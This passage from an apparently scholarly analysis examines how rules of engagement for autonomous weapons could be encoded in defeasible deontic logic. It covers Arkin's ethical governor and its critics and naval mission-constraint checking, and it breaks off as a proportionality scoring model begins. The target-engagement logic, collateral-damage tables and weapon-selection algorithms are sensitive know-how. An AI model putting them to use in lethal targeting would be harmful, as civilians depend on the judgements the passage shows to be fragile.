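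In symbols, let A(r) be the conditions of rule r, R[q] all the rules for q, and Rsd[q] the strict and defeasible ones among them. Then +∂q holds if +Δq holds, or if all of these do:

1. ∃r ∈ Rsd[q] such that ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a
2. −Δ∼q
3. ∀s ∈ R[∼q]: either ∃a ∈ A(s) with −∂a, or ∃t ∈ Rsd[q] such that t > s and ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a

For a permission to fire, the rules on the opposing side are the ones that forbid firing, and the reverse.

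The last requirement works like an argument in court, with a claim, objections and replies. The rule t that answers an objection need not be the rule that supports the claim. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) calls this team defeat and also describes versions of the logic without it. Since t has to rank above s, if two applicable rules conflict and neither has priority, the system proves neither conclusion.

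A program can compute the conclusions of these rules quickly. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, notes that this takes linear time, so doubling the number of rules roughly doubles the time. A finite set of such rules always yields an answer, even though *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) finds limits for machine ethics in general.

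### The enemy tank and the surrendering crew

Four rules and one priority are enough for the two enemy tanks on the road outside the village:

- r1: enemy tank ⇒ military objective
- r2: military objective, in zone ⇒ P fire
- r3: crew outside, hands raised ⇒ surrendering
- r4: surrendering ⇒ O¬fire
- r4 > r2

When the advancing tank enters the zone, the facts are "enemy tank" and "in zone". The derivation runs as follows:

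1. +∂ military objective. Rule r1 is applicable, and no rule supports the opposite.
2. −∂ surrendering. It is not a fact, and the conditions of r3 are missing.
3. +∂ P fire. Rule r2 is applicable, and the only rule against it, r4, lacks its condition.

These four rules ignore the villagers, so either another rule or a separate calculation would have to deal with incidental harm.

The other tank stops and its crew climb out. The facts now include "crew outside" and "hands raised", assuming the designer set a low enough threshold for labels that protect people.

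1. +∂ military objective, by r1 as before.
2. +∂ surrendering, by r3.
3. +∂ O¬fire. Rule r4 is applicable, and the only rule against it, r2, has lower priority.
4. −∂ P fire. Rule r2 is applicable, but r4 opposes it and no rule for firing outranks r4.

The author protected the crew without changing r1 or r2, but the protection depends on one line, r4 > r2. Without that line, r2 and r4 cancel each other and the robot derives neither a permission nor a prohibition. It then holds fire only if the component that controls the weapon requires a permission to fire.

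### The pickup truck under two rule sets

Suppose that the wind lifts the cover on the pickup, and the recogniser now reports two things, both above the threshold. There is a mounted gun on the bed, and there is a family aboard with mattresses and cooking pots. The author has written a rule for each:

- g1: mounted gun seen ⇒ military objective
- g2: family and household goods aboard ⇒ not a military objective

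Neither rule has priority. A lawyer could dispute g2, since an armed truck can still be a military objective with civilians on board. The example only requires two pieces of evidence that support opposite conclusions.

Two officers now try to write down the same intention, which is to fire only on military objectives inside the zone. One writes rule set A, which forbids fire unless the robot can prove a military objective:

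- a1: ⇒ O¬fire
- a2: military objective, in zone ⇒ P fire
- a2 > a1

Rule a1 has no conditions, so it always applies. The other officer writes rule set B, which permits fire in the zone unless the robot can prove that the target is not a military objective:

- b1: in zone ⇒ P fire
- b2: not a military objective ⇒ O¬fire
- b2 > b1

The two sets agree in clear cases. Both permit fire on the advancing tank and forbid it on a vehicle that the robot has shown to be civilian.

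The two rule sets give opposite results for the pickup. Rules g1 and g2 are both applicable and neither outranks the other, so the system reaches −∂ for both "military objective" and "not a military objective". In rule set A, a condition of a2 is unmet, so a1 is unopposed and the robot derives a prohibition on firing. In rule set B, the condition of b2 is unmet, so b1 is unopposed and the robot derives a permission to fire on the family's truck. Logicians call this treatment of conflict ambiguity blocking, because the conflict over what the truck is does not carry over to the conclusion about firing.

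Rule sets A and B differ in who benefits from doubt. A is much closer to the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but an officer reading both in ordinary English could easily mistake them for the same order.

Adding that kind of presumption to rule set B would not repair it. A natural way to write one is as a weak general rule, "⇒ not a military objective", which evidence of a gun can override. On the pickup, g1 overrides it. Rule g2 still only ties with g1, so "not a military objective" remains unproved and b1 still permits fire. The repair has to refer to the failure of proof itself. Governatori and Rotolo allow conditions of this kind, and with them the author could write:

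- b3: −∂ military objective ⇒ O¬fire
- b3 > b1

In words, the robot must not fire if it cannot prove that the vehicle is a military objective. The card's order to hold fire and report in cases of doubt needs the same device, because "you cannot tell what the vehicle is" describes the robot's evidence rather than the vehicle.

### Carrying the conflict forward

*A flexible framework for defeasible logics* defines a statement as ambiguous if one chain of reasoning supports it, another supports its opposite, and the priorities do not resolve the conflict. Under ambiguity propagation, the alternative to blocking, conclusions that depend on an ambiguous statement become ambiguous too.

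Governatori and Rotolo explain why lawyers might want either treatment. In their example, two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict about whether a defendant was responsible for an act. Under blocking, responsibility is not established, so the presumption of innocence applies and the defendant is not guilty. But if "not guilty" triggers another rule that compensates people whom the state wrongly accused, the defendant receives money even though the evidence was evenly balanced. Under propagation, the doubt about responsibility extends to "not guilty", so the defendant receives no compensation.

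Propagation requires only a small technical change: the system also tracks a status weaker than proof, called support and written σ. A statement has support if some chain of reasoning leads to it and no stronger rule defeats that chain. Blocking discards an opposing rule when its conditions are unproved, whereas propagation discards it only when they lack even support. More opposing rules therefore remain under propagation, which makes conclusions harder to prove.

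In rule set B, g2 supports "not a military objective", although the system cannot prove it. This support is enough for b2 to block b1, which it outranks, so the robot can no longer derive a permission to fire. It cannot derive a prohibition either, because b2's condition is still unproved.

Rule set A also changes, but the result is less welcome because it loses its prohibition. The support g1 gives to "military objective" is enough for a2, which has priority, to block a1. It is not enough for a2 to establish a permission, which would require proof of a military objective. Both rule sets therefore produce neither a permission nor a prohibition. What the robot does next depends on whether the check before the weapon requires an express permission or only the absence of a prohibition.

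| Rule set and treatment of conflict | Prohibition | Permission by rule | If the check requires a permission | If the check only looks for a prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blocking | Yes | No | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| B, blocking | No | Yes | May fire | May fire |
| A, propagation | No | No | Hold fire | May fire |
| B, propagation | No | No | Hold fire | May fire |

*A flexible framework for defeasible logics* suggests that propagation might be preferable when a wrong conclusion has serious consequences, because it draws fewer conclusions. This is only partly true for a weapon, because losing a permission makes the robot more cautious, but losing a prohibition makes it more dangerous if the system checks only for prohibitions before firing.

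The example of the surrendering crew is a better argument for propagation. Suppose one of them is holding something in his raised hand, perhaps a telephone, and the rules include the defeater "object in hand ⇝ not surrendering". Under blocking, the defeater prevents the robot from proving a surrender. Rule r4 then no longer applies, so r2 permits the robot to fire even though the crew may be surrendering. Under propagation, "surrendering" still has support from r3, so r4 still prevents the robot from proving that it may fire.

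*Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) presents a system in which a single rule set can require propagation for some conclusions and blocking for others. A designer could require every permission to fire to hold under propagation, while prohibitions would only have to hold under blocking. With rule set A, the robot would then derive an explicit order to hold fire on the pickup, and the crewman with the telephone would be safe too.

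Governatori and Rotolo compare propagation to the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and blocking to the civil standard, under which the more convincing side wins. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that a logic for everyday reasoning needs both. The comparison is limited because neither propagation nor blocking measures how strong the evidence is. A robot could satisfy the logic's version of "beyond reasonable doubt" with a label that scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, as long as no rule supported the opposite.

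### Permission by silence and missing evidence

The last column of the table relies on weak permission, which exists whenever the system fails to derive a prohibition. An express permission, which logicians usually call strong, comes from a rule that grants it. Governatori and Mullins illustrate the difference in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* with a simplified Italian tax code. Someone who has never lived in Italy may leave Italian income tax unpaid because no rule requires them to pay it. A rule expressly exempts residents whose home country has a tax treaty with Italy.

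Soldiers rely on weak permission all day, since no order authorises them to drink water or sit down. For lethal force, the reasonable default is the opposite, and a check that demands express permission provides it. Whoever writes the rules must then be careful about how they grant permission. Neufeld writes an exception to a ban as a defeater, which only stops the ban, while Governatori and Rotolo use a rule that concludes P. If the orders grant permission by defeater alone, a check that requires P fire will never let the tank fire.

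Conflicting duties raise the same issue. One order might require the robot to fire on any vehicle that breaks through a barrier, while another forbids firing on vehicles carrying children, and nobody has ranked them. Governatori and Mullins consider three answers for such conflicts in law: both acts are permissible, neither is, or the law has a gap. They prefer the first, partly because a judge has to decide the case. In the barrier case, this would permit the robot to fire. But a robot tank, unlike a judge, can hold fire and pass the question to a person, so the argument against leaving a gap is much weaker here.

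Missing evidence is a related problem. Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats any statement it cannot derive from its records as false. This works for a railway timetable because the timetable is complete, so passengers can safely conclude that there is no train at 3.15 if none is listed. A robot's record of a battlefield is never complete, and "no civilians recorded" may only mean that there was dust on the lens.

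Defeasible logic does not treat a statement as false just because the system cannot prove it. But a general rule still takes effect whenever the system cannot prove the exception, so under rule set B the system treats everything in the zone as a target until something shows otherwise. If the camera fails and the radar detects only that an object is in the zone, b1 permits fire. Under rule set A, the system would hold fire because that set requires positive evidence of a military objective.

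But rule set A would not protect a crew who surrendered behind their tank, out of sight. Adding r4 would not help, because r4 applies only when there is evidence of the surrender. The rule author could require a positive finding, such as "area searched and no one surrendering", before any permission to fire. That would make this exception safe, but requiring a finding for every exception would bring back the long list of conditions that defeasible logic was supposed to remove, and the robot could rarely satisfy them all. The rule author therefore has to decide, for each exception, whether a lack of evidence for it is enough to permit firing.

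### Duties after a breach

Some orders apply only after someone has broken another one. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses an example about fences to distinguish such orders from exceptions. A rule forbids a fence around a house. If the owner has a dog, a duty to have a fence overrides the ban, so the owner does nothing wrong by building one. An owner who builds a fence in breach of the ban must make it white.

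In defeasible deontic logic, "a ⊗ b" means that a is obligatory and that b becomes obligatory if a fails. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of a driver who must not make a U-turn at traffic lights and must pay a fine after making one. A rule for the robot tank might be "surrendering ⇒ O¬fire ⊗ report".

The traffic example is a poor model for a killing, because paying a fine can settle an illegal U-turn but no report can settle the death of a man who had surrendered. In this notation, a prohibition with nothing after it represents a breach that nothing can make up for. The rule writer can write the ban on firing that way and put the later duty to report in a separate rule, such as "surrendering, fired ⇒ O report".

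Either version depends on the robot detecting its own breach. If the recogniser misses the raised hands, the derivation contains no surrender and no prohibition, so the robot reports no breach. Its log shows a permitted shot at an enemy tank. Someone would have to compare the log with evidence from another source to find the mistake.

The order in which duties must be carried out can cause problems even when no rule has been breached. In a medical case that Dennis and Perea del Olmo encoded, their system derived that a doctor ought to obtain a patient's consent and ought to examine her. It did not derive that consent must come first, or that the duty to examine depends on her answer. An order to warn a driver and fire only if he ignores the warning has the same structure. A robot that derived both duties at once could warn the driver and fire at the same moment, and still technically obey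 the order. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest combining the rules with a logic of actions or plans, which they had not yet done.

### Default logic and answer set programming

Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1980, is a well-known relative of defeasible logic. Its rules have the form "if A holds and nothing rules out B, conclude B". Applied to the pickup, they produce two complete and consistent pictures, one in which the truck is a military objective and one in which it isn't. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* describes default logic as credulous, meaning that a reasoner may adopt either picture, while defeasible logics are sceptical, meaning that the reasoner withholds judgement.

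Answer set programming is a practical method in which a programmer writes rules and a solver searches for every consistent set of conclusions, called an answer set. In these rules, "not" means "the program has no proof of this". The pickup case again has two answer sets, and under rule set B one contains a permission to fire and the other a prohibition. If the robot acted on whichever set the solver found first, the order of the search would determine whether it fired. If it accepted only the conclusions found in both sets, it would derive neither the permission nor the prohibition, which in this case is the same result as under propagation.

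This affects weak permission too. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) proves that when one rule requires an act and another forbids it, a program that accepts only what all answer sets share gives no weak permission either way. Defeasible logic with blocking can give weak permission both to act and not to act, because it derives neither obligation. The paper's example is the rescue ship Sea Watch 3. In 2019, maritime law required the ship to help migrants in distress, and an Italian decree forbade it. Suppose that any ship free not to help must keep clear of the area. If the conflict between the two rules leaves the ship free not to help, staying nearby breaks the law. Otherwise, the ship may stay. Two correct programs given the same military orders could likewise derive different duties.

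The two methods can also work together. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, ran defeasible deontic rules for a robot planner through an answer set program. The notation therefore matters less than how conflicts between rules are handled. Whoever approves the rules of engagement should see that written down next to them.

### Kevin Schieman's objections

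All these derivations assume that someone has already turned the orders into tidy rules. In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy doubts that this is nearly as easy as it looks. He argues that people underestimate how hard it is to follow rules because they do it so well, though he does not claim that a machine could never follow the law.

His objection about varied kinds of rule starts from the fact that legal rules guide people in different ways. Some are commands, like a parent's instruction to put a dish in the dishwasher. Others define what participants in a practice must or may do. In chess, for example, White must move first, and a player may sometimes castle. Rules also range from the completely concrete to the very abstract, such as a duty to treat people with respect. A programmer has to make these differences explicit, even though a child feels them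 without naming them.

Defeasible deontic logic makes many kinds of rule explicit. In chess, for example, White's first move is an obligation and castling is a permission. Rules of classification can connect abstract words to concrete ones. Neufeld's example is a car at a red light, which may not proceed but may turn right if it is safe. The rules need to state that turning right counts as proceeding, and perhaps that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. This answers the objection about kinds of rule. It helps less with abstract duties, because somebody has to write all the classifications, and an order to take feasible precautions could need a different one on every road.

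The objection about shifting meaning concerns words like "reasonable", "necessary" and "proportionate". Schieman quotes a treaty provision on sea and air operations that requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on the standard of reasonableness, this rule can be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything. He cites research finding that people judge reasonableness by social norms, which differ between communities. Ordinary speech also leaves a lot out. When Schieman tells his son not to hit people, he means something closer to "never hit anyone unless they are physically harming you", and he still finds it hard to say exactly when hitting is justified.

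The best reply is that a machine doesn't need a definition of "reasonable" that holds everywhere, because a commander can set working definitions for one operation. For instance, a house within a stated distance of the target could count as nearby. A person then makes the judgement in advance and in writing, so a legal adviser can challenge it. But precise wording can still hide a choice between readings. Waldner and colleagues found that several faithful readings of one simple rule, which put a grid square off limits, produced very different rates of obedience. Working definitions also don't cover situations the commander didn't foresee.

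Schieman also objects that nobody applies a legal rule in isolation. A 1907 treaty forbids killing or wounding enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally understood as a ban on assassination, though a reader would not guess this from the text. In another of his examples, the Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross, while rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be collecting the wounded. Fighters had used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. The unmarked vehicles lacked the legal protection but served its purpose, and deciding how much that should count requires knowledge of the whole law and of the campaign.

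Rules of engagement exist partly to spare soldiers this work. They translate complex laws and policies into simpler instructions, according to the Asser Institute's *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* (2024). Lawyers and commanders can reason over the whole law before the operation and record the results as rules and priorities, so the robot reasons only over the card. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends rules of engagement for military AI because they are specific and concrete but flexible. Boddens Hosang, a senior legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, thinks the classic form can work for autonomous weapons, though armies may eventually need rules written for a weapon instead of its operator.

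This is a good reply for foreseeable conflicts, but it requires more preparation. If 30 rules permit fire and 30 forbid it, 900 pairs might conflict. A program can list the pairs that have no priority so that lawyers can rank them, but it cannot list the rules that nobody wrote. A soldier's card can be short because the soldier also knows something about the law and is supposed to notice when an order would mean killing prisoners. A robot that has only the card would act as if any rule missing from it did not exist.

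Schieman also considers a way around all three difficulties. A machine might not need to follow rules if its behaviour complies with them, and it could learn to comply from examples of lawful action. He has some sympathy for this idea but worries that the machine would learn something that only resembles the ban on attacking civilians, perhaps a ban with unintended exceptions, and that its makers could not inspect what it had learned. This worry counts in favour of written rules, because an officer who reads rule set B can find the line that puts the family in the pickup at risk and change it before the robot goes out.

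## The ethical governor

A robot needs some component to enforce its written rules of engagement, and the best-known worked-out design for one is the ethical governor. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology completed a prototype in 2009 and demonstrated it on a simulated aircraft, but the same design would fit a robot tank.

The name comes from James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin's version is software that sits between the robot's control program and the weapon. It allows or cancels each attack the control program proposes, but never proposes one itself. Its designers describe it as largely a bolt-on part, so an army could in principle add it to a robot whose other software contains no legal rules.

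The US Army paid for the work with a grant that *Communications of the ACM* puts at $300,000 over three years, covering an opinion survey, the design and a test version. Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009) reports that 56 per cent of those surveyed objected to an autonomous robot taking human life. Yet 59 per cent thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an unethical order, which is roughly what the governor does. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

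### From evidence to the gate

The designers' goal is that every response ρ the robot carries out satisfies ρ ∉ P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, where P<sub>l-unethical</sub> is the set of all unethical lethal responses. The formula doesn't specify how to tell which responses belong to that set, so the governor's parts have to determine this.

Perception software first gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty score λ. People set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If a target's score is below the threshold for its class, the robot may not attack it, but the design allows the robot to manoeuvre for a better look.

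The governor then combines the sensor data with mission data, such as a map of the zones where the robot may attack, to produce logical assertions like "target within kill zone" or "target near a medical facility". It puts these on a shared list called the evidence blackboard. The governor rebuilds the list every time the control program proposes an action, so an assertion disappears when the data behind it change.

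The rules are in two databases. One holds prohibitions from the law of war, and changing it requires two-key permission. The other holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which can be prohibitions or obligations to engage. Each entry has a logical condition, a mark that shows whether the entry is active, and a plain-language description for the operator. The condition for protecting cultural property, for instance, is "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark".

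A small logic interpreter, written in the programming language Lisp, compares the active rules with the blackboard. The governor runs only while someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and while military necessity exists. An attack must then pass four checks in order:

1. The target's certainty score reaches its threshold.
2. The condition of every active prohibition is false.
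3. The condition of at least one active obligation to engage is true.
4. At least one available weapon and release position would break no prohibition and keep the expected harm within a set limit.

If F is the set of active prohibitions and O the set of active obligations, the first three checks are λ ≥ τ, ∀f ∈ F: ¬f, and ∃o ∈ O: o. If any check fails, the last component, the lethality permitter, blocks the attack and the robot resumes its mission. The planning software receives the name of the rule that caused the refusal, so that it or a human commander can look for another action.

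The third check requires a duty to fire, which is more than the express permission discussed in the previous section. The prototype has no category for "may fire", so an order such as "you may fire on military objectives inside the marked zone" would never allow the robot to fire unless its writer rephrased it as a duty, like the prototype's "Enemy convoys must be engaged". This removes the choice that a permission leaves to a soldier. In the demonstrations, the control program proposed an attack on every enemy target it identified, and with such a program the robot attacks every target that passes the checks.

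### Weapons and military necessity

For the fourth check, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position that would do so. It throws out positions that would break a prohibition, such as one where the blast would damage a hospital. For the rest it estimates the damage to buildings and the number of casualties, and keeps the position with the lowest total. It then looks up whether the target is important enough to justify that much collateral damage, the designers' term for incidental harm:

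| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If even the best position is over the limit, the governor moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon stays within the limit, it blocks the attack.

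The designers invented the values in the table for their examples. Levels 3 and 4 have identical limits, and level 5 has no limit, so a target with the highest rating would justify any number of civilian deaths if no prohibition applied.

The published algorithm also stops at the first weapon that passes. It finds the least harmful position for that weapon without checking whether a smaller weapon would do less harm. This affected one of the two demonstrations.

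### Two simulated attacks

Both demonstrations used an uncrewed aircraft in MissionLab, a simulator for autonomous robots. The aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs, and flew a set route over an area with two zones where it could attack.

In the first case, the aircraft found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside a permitted zone and the aircraft had identified them with confidence, so the control program proposed an attack. But the prototype classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the blackboard also recorded that the target was near one. This triggered the prohibition on attacking cultural property, and the governor blocked the attack.

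The result is humane, but it depended on where the ceremony was held. None of the designers' example assertions concerns funerals or mourners. If the soldiers had held it in an open field, that prohibition would not have applied, and any protection for civilians among them would have depended on the harm estimate.

The second case involved an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out the attack as a whole, and the order to engage enemy convoys applied. The governor then searched for a position from which to release a bomb. It rejected one that would have damaged the hospital, and the harm limit ruled out damage to the apartment building. It found a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed the attack.

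The designers had rated targets in this area at 2 out of 5, which permits only low collateral damage, so a possible death in the taxi evidently counted as low. They explain that no release position could have completely removed the risk to civilians, which may be true of the bomb, but the aircraft also had missiles. In the prototype's made-up weapon data, the bomb endangers noncombatants within 2,000 feet and the missile only within 20 feet. The missile might have spared the taxi, though its chance of success against a small convoy is 20 per cent in the same data, compared with 90 per cent for the bomb. A commander could reasonably have chosen the bomb, but the duty to take precautions requires someone to consider the missile, and the algorithm stopped before doing so.

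In both cases the governor applied its rules correctly to the facts it received, but neither case tested whether a robot could obtain those facts. The designers call accurate target identification, with a reliable measure of uncertainty, a major assumption of their research, though they believe it is ultimately possible. The European benchmark described earlier suggests that this is still a large assumption.

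### Missing facts, surrender and exceptions

The prototype's prohibitions rely on the closed-world assumption, so they fail when the data leave out a protected site. Suppose the villagers opened a clinic in their school last week, but the robot's map still shows a school. The blackboard contains no assertion about a medical facility, so the condition of the hospital prohibition is false and the second check passes. The harm estimate would also be wrong, because it would leave out the patients.

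The first and third checks are safer because they require positive evidence. A robot tank with this governor would hold fire on an unknown shape, but that would not protect people near a well-identified enemy tank. Requiring a search for protected sites, like the search for surrendering crew suggested in the previous section, would protect those people only as well as the latest search.

The order of the checks leaves a gap in how the algorithm handles surrender. One step treats surrendered or wounded targets as noncombatants and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner, but the program reaches this step only after a prohibition has blocked the attack.

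Suppose the robot tank facing the surrendering crew outside the village has this governor and an order to engage enemy tanks. If the database prohibits attacking people who are surrendering, and the recogniser detects the surrender, the governor blocks the shot and moves to the step about prisoners. Without that prohibition, it goes on to choose a weapon. The designers show three of the prohibitions used in their demonstrations, on mission boundaries, cultural property and hospitals, and mention that there were others. One of the others may have covered surrender, but neither demonstration tested it. When the philosopher Robert Sparrow took up the question of whether autonomous weapons could recognise surrender, he found almost no discussion of it in the literature.

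The prototype cannot rank an exception above a prohibition, because any prohibition whose conditions are met stops the attack, whatever the other rules say. For example, an old fort may lose its protection as cultural property if the enemy uses it as a firing position. To allow an attack on the fort, the rule's author has to write the exception into the prohibition itself, or an operator has to switch the prohibition off for the mission, which would also remove the protection from every church and museum in the area.

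This rigid order has the merit that the robot holds fire when a ban conflicts with an order to engage. It is also fairly easy to change. The designers say that a more sophisticated reasoning engine could replace their interpreter. A defeasible one could handle the fort, but no reasoning engine could supply the missing clinic.

### Critics of the governor

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wants a ban on autonomous lethal targeting. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he calls the governor a "back-end system" because it relies entirely on information from sensing systems that others have yet to develop. He is right about the prototype, and its designers admit this dependence, but they disagree with him about the prospects for developing such systems. Sharkey suspects that computers may not feasibly be able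 to distinguish soldiers from civilians as well as humans do, though he does not claim to have proved it.

He goes too far when he writes that the governor has no inference engine, since the Lisp interpreter is one, though it can only evaluate simple conditions. His larger complaint is that the governor cannot do the common-sense reasoning a soldier uses to tell a threat from a bystander. He also complains that it has no method for resolving conflicts between laws in new situations. It does have a crude one, which is to hold fire whenever a ban applies, but this doesn't help it decide whether a ban covers a case the ban's author never imagined.

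Sharkey's best point is about proportionality. He separates the easy problem of choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce collateral damage from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. The governor's search for a release position addresses the easy problem. For the hard one, it relies on the necessity table and on a rating from 1 to 5 that somebody gave the target. That judgement is therefore made by a person rather than the machine, possibly days earlier and without knowing that there would be a taxi.

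Sharkey also objects to the project's language. Arkin later added an "ethical adaptor" with a variable called guilt, which increases each time the system registers a violation. Under the rule "if V<sub>guilt</sub> > Max<sub>guilt</sub>, then P<sub>l-ethical</sub> = ∅", the set of permitted lethal responses becomes empty once guilt passes a limit, and the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. The mechanism is sensible under either name, because a robot that keeps making mistakes ought to stop shooting. But Sharkey observes that people must report the violations to the system. A robot that failed to detect a surrender would not register the violation on its own.

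*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) criticizes the comparison with Watt's steam governor, arguing that it hides a conflict of interest that did not arise with Watt's device. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, since a runaway engine could wreck his mill. But an army may want an attack that the ethical governor would block, and the same army sets the thresholds, rates the targets and decides which rules are active. The design also lets an operator overrule a refusal. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that this would require two people's approval and send a message to military lawyers for review. The record might deter a reckless operator, but would offer much less protection if the commanders also wanted the attack.

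*Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (Fleischman, 2015) goes further and calls research on the governor immoral, an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes autonomous weapons look acceptable. It also argues that combat changes too quickly for anyone to build a formal system that covers it correctly, and cites Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's argument that such a system would need a complete description of all the relevant rules and aspects of the situation. That standard is too strict, because soldiers also act on incomplete descriptions, and the law requires them to do what is feasible. It would be fairer to require the governor to detect when its description is too incomplete to justify firing, but the missing clinic shows that it fails this test too.

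Arkin's main answer to doubts about machine morality, which Fleischman quotes, is that a robot only has to apply moral principles that people have already laid down, not work out its own. He thinks armies would not want a battlefield robot, or a soldier, to do otherwise. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the governor needs a conscience, but it doesn't settle whether the robot can tell when a principle applies. Schieman had this worry about rules in general, and Sharkey has it about sensors. Arkin also replies that civilian casualties in war are already unacceptable and that scientists should use technology to reduce them. A later section discusses this moral case.

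Arkin said that he finished the prototype, handed it in and received little or no feedback from the Army, although the Defense Department kept talking to him. He has since extended the idea beyond war. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argue that robots that look after elderly people or children will also need enforceable moral standards.

### Constraints written into mission orders

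A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, which trains US Navy officers, chose to put the constraints into the mission orders. One member of the group, the philosopher George Lucas (2013), argues that there is no need to imitate human moral thinking, because a machine that works reliably, safely and within the law would be enough and is far more feasible.

*Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes the method for underwater robots. The software design copies the way a warship divides its work. The top layer acts like a captain and chooses the next goal, the middle layer carries out tasks as the officers would, and the bottom layer works the controls like the crew. The top layer uses only the success or failure of each goal, with no measurements or probabilities, and the orders specify what comes next in either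 case.

Their example is a short search mission:

- Search area A. After a success, take a sample there. After a failure, go on to area B.
- Take the sample. After a success, go on to area B. After a failure, go to the recovery point.
- Search area B, then try to meet a second robot in area C, whatever the result of the search.
- After the attempt to meet, go to the recovery point. Arriving completes the mission, and failing to arrive aborts it.

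These orders allow 18 different runs, so a person can go through all of them before the robot leaves harbour. The test program prints an order, the person types in whether it succeeded, and the program prints the next one. Once the orders have passed, a senior mission specialist approves them and can reasonably accept legal responsibility for any errors in them.

Each goal has a yes-or-no question attached to it as a constraint. In one test, the person answered that an ethical search of area A was impossible, and the program moved on to area B. A second "no" aborted the mission. During a real mission, the answers could come from a supervisor or from the robot's sensors. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, gives no-fly zones, time limits and prior permission as examples of constraints. If an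 enemy submarine escaped into a marine reserve that the robot is forbidden to enter, the robot would give up the chase or refer the decision to a commander.

A governor could check the same constraints at the moment of firing, but mission orders let people see each constraint next to the action it limits and the step that follows a refusal. An officer reading orders for the road outside the village could notice that no constraint covered surrender. The same omission would be harder to spot in a governor's database, which is a long list of separate rules.

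This method is easier to use at sea than on land. Brutzman and colleagues point out that charts show most seabed structures, that ships are easy to locate, and that few civilians work underwater. Sparrow, who doubts much of Arkin's case, accepts in *Robots and respect* that confining autonomous weapons to narrowly restricted domains may make it much easier to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. A village road is among the least restricted domains in which a robot tank could operate.

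Checking every run by hand also works only for short missions. If each goal could succeed or fail and every result led to a different next step, ten goals in a row would allow 1,024 runs. In the newer version of the method, described in Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, a goal can also stop because continuing would break a constraint, which often calls for a different response from an ordinary failure. With three possible results per goal, ten goals could allow 59,049 runs.

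The researchers therefore use software for part of the checking. They translate the orders into an ontology, a formal description of the vehicles, goals and constraints and how they relate. A reasoning program can then prove, on certain assumptions, that no possible run of the mission breaks a constraint. The school has applied the approach to four standard maritime missions, but none involves a road with civilian traffic.

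The ontology language the team chose does not treat unrecorded facts as false, so the reasoning program does not conclude that a clinic is absent just because it is missing from the records. But when a mission description lacks something that a rule requires, the program sometimes infers that an unknown object fills the gap instead of reporting an error. It can also conclude that two differently named objects are the same one. The team has been looking at another checking language to avoid these problems.

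Brutzman and colleagues assume that whoever writes the plan has already resolved any conflicts between duties. They also assume that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise when it is about to break a constraint. The ontology records this ability as a property, "canIdentify", which links a vehicle to each constraint it can recognise. If an engineer entered that a robot tank can identify a surrendering crew, the program could produce a valid proof that the tank would never fire on one, even if nobody had tested whether its recogniser could detect raised hands.

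## Weighing civilian harm by formula

A rule can forbid firing on a surrendering crew outright, but protecting the villagers near the advancing enemy tank requires weighing incidental harm against military advantage. Arkin's governor relied largely on its necessity table for this. Zurek and colleagues propose that a machine calculate the balance. Their 2023 model scores every attack the machine could make and puts the scores through a series of tests.

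The model exists on paper and is not tied to any particular weapon. Its steps follow NATO's targeting procedure, which commanders use to choose targets and weapons. A commander could hand the machine all the tests or only one, and would remain legally responsible for the attack either way.

### From options to scores

One part of the model produces numbers and may use machine learning. The other applies the tests, which are written as explicit rules so that a person can check afterwards why the machine chose an attack.

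An option is a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery. The software prepares the options in five steps:

1. It lists the options available in the current situation.
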